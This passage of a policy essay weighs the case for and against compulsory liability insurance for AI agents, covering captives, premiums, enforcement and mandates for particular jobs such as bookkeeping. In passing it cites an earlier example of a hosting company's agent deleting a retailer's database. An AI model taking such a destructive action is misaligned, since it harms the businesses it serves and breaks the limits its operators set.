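Large companies also carry much of their own risk. Weil and colleagues think the case for compulsory cover is weak for carmakers, which, unlike most individual drivers, can pay damages out of revenue. Many large companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Captives satisfy many insurance laws, but Trout expects them to do little or nothing to correct an overconfident parent. Faure and Li (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* that the oil company BP had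 no outside insurance for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster and still paid enormous damages. BP's ability to pay was good for the victims, but the spill happened even though BP had known it would bear the cost.

### The case for compulsory agent insurance

Many companies that build or deploy agents look more like the bookkeeping firm than like BP. Weil and colleagues argue for compulsory cover partly because many AI developers are start-ups that could not pay a large award. They also expect better technology to make driving safer but to make agents riskier, since a more capable agent can do more damage when its goals go wrong or somebody misuses it. (The research arm of a Japanese insurer, Aioi Nissay Dowa, funded their report, and three of the seven authors worked for the insurer or its research arm.)

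Faure and Li are more cautious, and object to a 2020 European Parliament resolution that would have required insurance for every "high-risk" AI system, because a system can be high-risk without threatening to bankrupt anyone. Software that screens job applicants can treat people unfairly, which is a good reason to regulate it, but the employer can usually pay for the harm. A restaurant's serving robot seems less risky, but if it spilled hot food on several customers and burned them, the restaurant might not be able to pay. Faure and Li would make insurance compulsory when the likely damage could exceed what the liable party owns, as it easily can for ordinary drivers.

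Compulsory cover would also limit adverse selection, because careful firms could not drop their insurance when the price reflected the average risk, though a firm that disliked the price could still stop using agents. But the careful drivers in the earlier example would then pay $125 a year towards other people's carelessness, and they would have no reason to stay careful unless the insurer learned to tell them from the careless ones.

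More policies would produce more claims to learn from, as they did for cars. But a mandate has to require insurers to report those claims in a common form, or each insurer will keep its own separate records. Trout adds that when the law requires customers to keep buying cover, an insurer can make them safer without the risk that they drop it.

### The case against it

A liability policy pays only what its holder legally owes. The hosting company whose agent deleted the retailer's database owed £24,000 under its contract, so compulsory insurance would have paid only that much of the £200,000 loss. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), written about a draft report for California's governor, argues more generally that insurance "likely will not work without liability".

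Legislators have moved slowly on AI developers' liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53 does not focus on liability and limits penalties to $1 million. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have done more to hold developers liable. In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court, but would not require developers to carry insurance.

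Insurers may also be unable to set a sensible price, or unwilling to sell at any price. Trout reports that technology companies usually pay between 0.3% and 3% of the policy limit each year for cover against their professional mistakes. Insurers told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for the leading AI developers might cost 6% to 10% of the limit, and that cover above about $500 million might not be available. At 8%, a start-up that had to buy $10 million of cover would pay $800,000 a year.

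If the law requires insurance and nobody will sell it, the activity has to stop. Faure and Li warn that insurers would become "de facto licensors" of AI, able to shut down a useful product just because they didn't understand it. Allen argues that even without a mandate, many American businesses already treat an activity they can't insure as prohibited.

Faure and Li would therefore let companies prove that they can pay in other ways, such as a bank guarantee, a bond, their own reserves or a pool. Shipowners have long covered one another's liabilities through mutual clubs, and can often judge a fellow member's carelessness better than an outside insurer could. Trout, by contrast, would forbid the largest developers to use captive insurers. The two proposals have different aims. A guarantee from a rich parent company can ensure that victims are paid, but it does not bring in an outsider to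 check the company's safety.

A mandate can also produce policies that satisfy the law but cover very little. Trout expects this from a broad mandate that sets limits of around $100 million and lets insurers write exclusions, because they would exclude catastrophes and compete on price for the rest. European motor insurance law prevents the worst cases by letting injured people claim directly from the insurer, which generally cannot refuse to pay because of a dispute with the policyholder. A law on AI agents would need a similar rule and a list of losses that no policy may exclude.

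Enforcing an insurance mandate may be the hardest part. A car needs a number plate, which lets police check in seconds whether it is insured. But anyone with a bank card can set up an AI agent within minutes, and someone who downloads an open model doesn't need to deal with a provider. Weil and colleagues concede that it would be hard to make likely misusers buy insurance, especially if they use open models. Law-abiding firms would therefore pay premiums while the people most likely to do harm stayed uninsured.

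### A general mandate or one for particular jobs

These objections are weaker against a mandate for a few defined jobs, such as paying invoices from clients' accounts, than against one for every business that uses an agent.

| What has to exist first | For all business agents | For defined high-risk jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A definition | A legal test that separates agents from other software | A list of jobs and permissions |
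| Somebody who is liable | New rules on contract limits and purely financial losses | Often an existing professional duty to the client |
| Evidence that firms may be unable to pay | Impossible to give for businesses of every kind | A comparison of likely losses with the assets of firms in that trade |
| A checkpoint | A new register, or checks by model providers | An existing licence or professional register |
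| A way to count exposure | No single unit works | Payments, bookings or another unit of work |
| Willing insurers | Enough for millions of very different businesses | Enough for one trade |
| Minimum terms | One policy for very different losses | A limit and list of covered losses to suit the job |

A general mandate would not meet most of these conditions in 2026. Insurers are still adding exclusions, and many would probably withdraw from the market if a law required them to cover everything. Legislators could begin by ending silent cover and requiring insurers to report the claims they pay for agents' mistakes. This would produce some of the missing data without forcing anyone to buy or sell insurance.

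A mandate for particular jobs doesn't address a failure that hits thousands of firms on the same day. Trout proposes covering such failures by requiring a handful of leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance for named catastrophes, through a mutual they would own together. Joint ownership would give rival developers and their engineers a reason to inspect one another's work. If the developers failed to form a mutual, the government would make insurers share the risk. But the premium would depend on the chance of events that have never happened, so it would be a poor measure of risk for years.

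English solicitors show how a mandate for a particular job can work. Their regulator requires every firm to carry at least £2 million or £3 million of cover for each claim, depending on the type of firm, and sets minimum policy terms. A firm that cannot find an insurer gets 90 days of extended cover and then has to close. Insurers act as gatekeepers, but they have decades of claims to guide them, and the extended cover protects clients while the firm looks for an insurer or winds down.

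Bookkeeping would be a reasonable place to try this with agents. British bookkeeping firms already have to register with a supervisor under the money-laundering rules, and that supervisor could ask for proof of insurance from any firm that makes payments for its clients. The requirement should apply whether a clerk or an agent makes the payment. Otherwise a firm could avoid a £20,833 premium by going back to clerks, even if they made more mistakes. Insurers also lack a human benchmark for agents. Covering both would give them one, because they could compare claims per payment for clerks and agents doing the same job.
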